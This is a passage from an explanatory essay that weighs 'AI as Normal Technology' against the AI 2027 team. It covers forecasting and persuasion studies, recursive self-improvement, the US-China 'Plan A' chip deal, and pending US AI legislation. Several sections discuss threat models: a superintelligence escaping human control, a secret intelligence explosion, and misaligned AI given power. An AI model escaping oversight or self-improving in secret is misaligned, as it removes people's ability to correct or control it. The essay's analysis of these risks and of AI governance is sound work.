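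Alexander rejects the category of speculative risk. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16 to 40 per cent. Someone with perfect foresight would put the chance of each, nuclear war and AI catastrophe, at either 0 or 100 per cent. He also recalls that in early March 2020 some people thought a global Covid pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it required unproven assumptions.

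The distinction is useful because it separates risks that research might rule out from risks that it can't. But calling a risk speculative doesn't make it small. A 2 per cent chance of an asteroid strike was a reason to keep measuring, and would have been a poor reason to relax before the measurements came in.

### Why self-improvement would not be enough

Narayanan and Kapoor think outside obstacles, such as the need to test ideas in the world, keep self-improvement from producing superintelligence. To find out whether a drug or an economic policy works, someone has to try it on people, and societies limit such experiments for good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, without a sudden moment when self-improvement begins. In 2025 they still thought the field was nowhere close to it.

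Alexander answers that gradual change can be very fast. AI 2027 also describes gradual change, with progress that keeps accelerating rather than jumping suddenly. He also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so learning to drive on real roads doesn't have to take two decades. The software took that long because it learned less from each example than a person does, and future AI may learn from far fewer examples.

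Each point holds for a different kind of knowledge. Alexander is right about driving, because a better learner can get by with less experience. In medicine, a brilliant researcher may need fewer trials but still can't learn a drug's five-year effects in a month, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. How much AI can do in the meantime with knowledge that doesn't require waiting is less clear, and neither team has measured it.

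Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer Alexander point by point because they felt his critique "mostly talks past us". But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if developers achieve recursive self-improvement. This concession is in tension with their advice that a new breakthrough should not make readers more skeptical of their view. It also makes the evidence of accelerating research at Anthropic relevant to their thesis, even if that evidence does not show a self-sustaining loop.

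### Can AI out-forecast trained people?

AI as Normal Technology makes two testable predictions. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly people working in teams with simple software. It predicts the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The paper argues that AI far surpasses people only in tasks such as chess, where human limitations, notably speed, matter a great deal. It argues that in many other tasks, chance limits what anyone can achieve, and trained people are already close to that limit.

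Alexander sees no reason why the limit of forecasting should be the human level. In 1980, he says, people would have put it at the level of professional pundits. Researchers later identified *superforecasters*, people who predict events unusually well, and then found that combining many forecasts did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never thought human ability was fixed, and that better data and tools, including AI, will improve human forecasts too. They claim that enormous amounts of computation will add little to what a trained team can do with modest tools.

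Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. In the newest comparison, the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

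This is an imperfect test of the prediction. The spring questions came from 17 categories, according to Metaculus, and included how many cars Tesla would deliver. Metaculus also produces a team's forecast by combining its members' forecasts, for instance by taking the median on yes-or-no questions, rather than having experts argue until they reach a better answer.

Whether the human forecasters worked in teams also matters for a result more favorable to AI. In July, soon after Alexander published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.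 But the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but its objection is directly relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which specified teams.

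So far the prediction holds, since AI has caught up with trained people without clearly passing them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit, AI should level off around here, and a clear lead over expert teams on geopolitical questions would be strong evidence against them. AI's speed might give it such a lead. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best humans. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks it is close, and says a model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. If that much extra research improves forecasts, speed matters more in forecasting than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed.

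### Can AI out-persuade trained people?

Speed already matters in persuasion. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

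The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study and practice against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap closed when the AI was made to write at human speed and length. Without those limits, it wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

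In the last experiment, AI competed with professional fundraisers to persuade people to give some of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The money was real, but the result does not meet Narayanan and Kapoor's condition. In the essay, more than a year earlier, they had dismissed a test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because the cost was small and people often give to charity willingly, and a test with £1 at stake is even weaker. The effects also faded. AI's effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after about ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new decision about donating about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations.

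The prediction about self-interest therefore still stands, partly because it would be hard to test ethically, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that trained people were already near the limit of persuasion and that human slowness was irrelevant to most real tasks. In text conversations about politics, however, expert persuaders did much worse than AI, apparently in large part because they were slower. Narayanan and Kapoor did acknowledge that limited human patience might complicate their prediction, but they did not say how large an AI advantage they would discount for that reason. The finding also matters for their argument about control, because they expected AI to be easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded.

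## What should governments do on each view, and where do the authors agree?

In the last part of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can't compromise between the two views, because a defense against one danger can make another worse. If a superintelligence might escape human control, it helps to limit powerful AI to a few organizations and monitor them closely. But if the main danger is that people will use AI to attack or exploit others, concentrating power adds to it. On that view it is safer to make capable AI widely available, including as *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. However, wide release might also include an AI that nobody can control.

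Policymakers often handle uncertainty by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the best total. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this for AI catastrophe because they think the probabilities have no basis. Car insurers can count past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar past events or precise model, so they give personal judgements, which often differ by factors of ten or more. It is also unclear whether some restrictions would lower or raise the risk.

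They also object on moral grounds, arguing that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many scholars who opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill did so for this reason.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their own assumptions are wrong. One aim is to reduce uncertainty. Researchers know very little about how criminals and terrorists use AI, and the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, which are selective. Governments could fund better research and require companies to disclose more about how people use AI and how it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that researchers with opposing worldviews run studies together.

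"AI as Normal Technology" mainly recommends building resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from unexpected harm. Many of its proposals are useful on either view: early warning systems, technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers, and help for people who defend software against attacks. It also favors more competition, open-weight releases, and several regulators instead of one. It acknowledges that these three measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, so it advises governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

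That advice works better for regulatory agencies than for AI models. A government can merge two agencies, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nobody can control how open weights spread after release. A government that permits such releases is relying on catastrophe being unlikely, whether or not it estimates the probability.

Nonproliferation limits who may build or hold powerful AI, through measures such as licenses for developers, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't last, because the methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. They also argue that it creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread easily because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one dominant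 AI model could likewise expose every product built on it. They would rather guard against bioterrorism by restricting dangerous materials and equipment, which works no matter where an attacker got the instructions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to encourage AI diffusion. In 2000 an American law made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online commerce. The number of registered drones rose rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small ones in 2016. Badly drawn rules can slow diffusion. If a law classes all insurance software as high-risk, a program that reads scanned forms may face the same burden as one that decides claims. They would also strengthen social safety nets and tax AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

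### Does AI need extraordinary regulation?

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but not their argument about safety. They describe his criticism and answer it in a 2026 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson argues that AI, unlike earlier technologies, develops abilities that surprise even its makers, and that this justifies "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never relied on slow diffusion to prevent misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. They say the risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

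Thompson left "extraordinary" undefined, so they offer three signs of it: the government acts on anticipated harms instead of ones that have occurred, restricts toolmakers instead of wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal legislative process. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification has to be. Controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and was feasible partly because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rival states can match the leading models within months.

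Narayanan and Kapoor also point to software that finds security flaws automatically. These tools have outperformed people for years and are free to anyone, yet they are used mainly for defense. The precedent is more encouraging for companies with good security teams than for schools, hospitals and power grids, which Narayanan and Kapoor agree are at real risk. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful extra time. They also concede that resilience requires Congress and many agencies to pass laws, spend money and cooperate, which the federal government does badly. This is a serious weakness in their case, because Thompson can answer that restrictions are the better choice if the government can impose them but won't build the defenses.

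### Plan A

The AI 2027 team introduced their scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation". In July 2026 their AI Futures Project published a recommendation, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It is also a scenario with specific dates, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Under the deal, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones, and move them to data centers that each side's auditors can inspect. Neither government has to trust the other, because each can see what the other is doing with nearly all its chips.

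Kokotajlo set out the plan's principles in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The deal would ban AI from rapidly improving itself through automated research. Companies would publish how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. In an interview for Axios' *First look*, he said they should disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. This disclosure and the slower pace would let more companies and countries catch up. Each side would put its new data centers where the other could destroy them if the deal broke down, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

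In the mid-2030s, both countries pause at AI as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centers, and the pause can continue until the problem is solved. Even so, the economy could double every year, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans would have jobs, with a "citizen's dividend" paying for everyone's needs. Alexander argues against going much slower because arms control agreements tend to collapse and a country that had hidden the missing 1.5 per cent of chips might eventually use them to build a dangerous AI.

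Plan A partly avoids Narayanan and Kapoor's dilemma by restricting hardware and the pace of research while spreading knowledge and access. They share its aim of preventing a monopoly. But joint licensing of the world's AI chips is nonproliferation on a far larger scale than the export controls they call modest, and it is justified by a harm that has not yet happened.

### What if the deal breaks down?

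In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the loudest objection to Plan A is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so nobody should make sacrifices to slow it down. He thinks it is coming soon, but agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if AI remained a normal technology. This objection restates the disagreement between the two teams. Tom Davidson's objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* is more damaging, because he accepts the danger and asks whether the plan might increase it.

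The world keeps building chips during the pause. By Davidson's reading of the plan, total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway self-improvement about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, self-improvement would therefore run 25 times (5²) faster than it would have without the deal. If it failed in 2040, self-improvement would run 625 times (5⁴) faster. A transition that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

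If one country cheats, the plan calls for the other to destroy the cheater's data centers. Davidson doubts that a government would do it. China would hesitate to bomb America's data centers because America would then bomb China's, just as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks. Each country would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots that could quickly replace the data centers, and by 2040 these would make up most of the physical economy.

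The plan's own modelling makes this worry harder to dismiss. In a LessWrong discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's survey, a comment written in the team's voice estimates about a 10 per cent chance that a secret project reaches top-expert level undetected before 2040, and about a 50 per cent chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens by then. A weakened deal need not end in a race, but at those odds much depends on what happens if the plan fails.

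Davidson leans towards freezing chip production first and letting algorithms improve slowly. If that turned out badly, governments could add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. But developers with less computing power may have to use AIs whose reasoning people can't read. He is unsure which approach is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A overall. The team calls his criticism constructive in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*.

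The plan's authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if it happens. He also supports smaller steps that one country can take alone, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring companies to use most of their computing power, perhaps 80 per cent, for serving customers instead of research.

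### What the two teams agree on

The two teams already agreed on some of those smaller steps. In July 2025 Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then brought more of the two teams together and drafted a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the others revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November.

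Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI 2027 team agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI within the decade would not be normal. They thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They disagreed about how much the benchmark scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while the AI 2027 team treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own research.

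Both teams accept that alignment is unsolved. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never to give one enough power to cause a catastrophe. They disagree about whether other controls would work against a misaligned superhuman AI.

They also agree that today's AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. The AI 2027 team would consider giving an AI such control once developers had rigorously shown that it was safe. In Plan A this happens around 2040, when aligned AIs get the final say over nuclear weapons so that no human can launch them in a coup. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to remain in control in the long term too.

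Both teams want independent auditors to examine leading models during training as well as at the end, and laws that require developers to disclose their safety measures. Their joint essay in Asterisk records no disagreement about these measures or about the need for more technical expertise in government. Plan A goes much further and calls for companies to publish nearly all their research.

Both sides agree that an intelligence explosion, in which a company's AI rapidly improved itself, could be catastrophic if it happened in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automated research would cause one, but they too want information about new capabilities and safety incidents to reach the public quickly.

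### How close is American policy?

The federal government has so far pursued independent audits through voluntary promises. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the 31st of that month. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later. The accord is a step towards what the two teams want, but they asked for legal requirements. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study show that outside assessors still depend on a company's consent.

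Three proposals in Congress would go further. According to the publication Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. That would give the government some of the expertise both teams want. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is close to the licensing that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. Approval at release would also come too late to stop a secret intelligence explosion, because a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it.

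The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would address that problem more directly by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which resembles the first principle of Plan A and goes well beyond anything in the joint essay. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, a few months after the date Kokotajlo most recently forecast for the Automated Coder.
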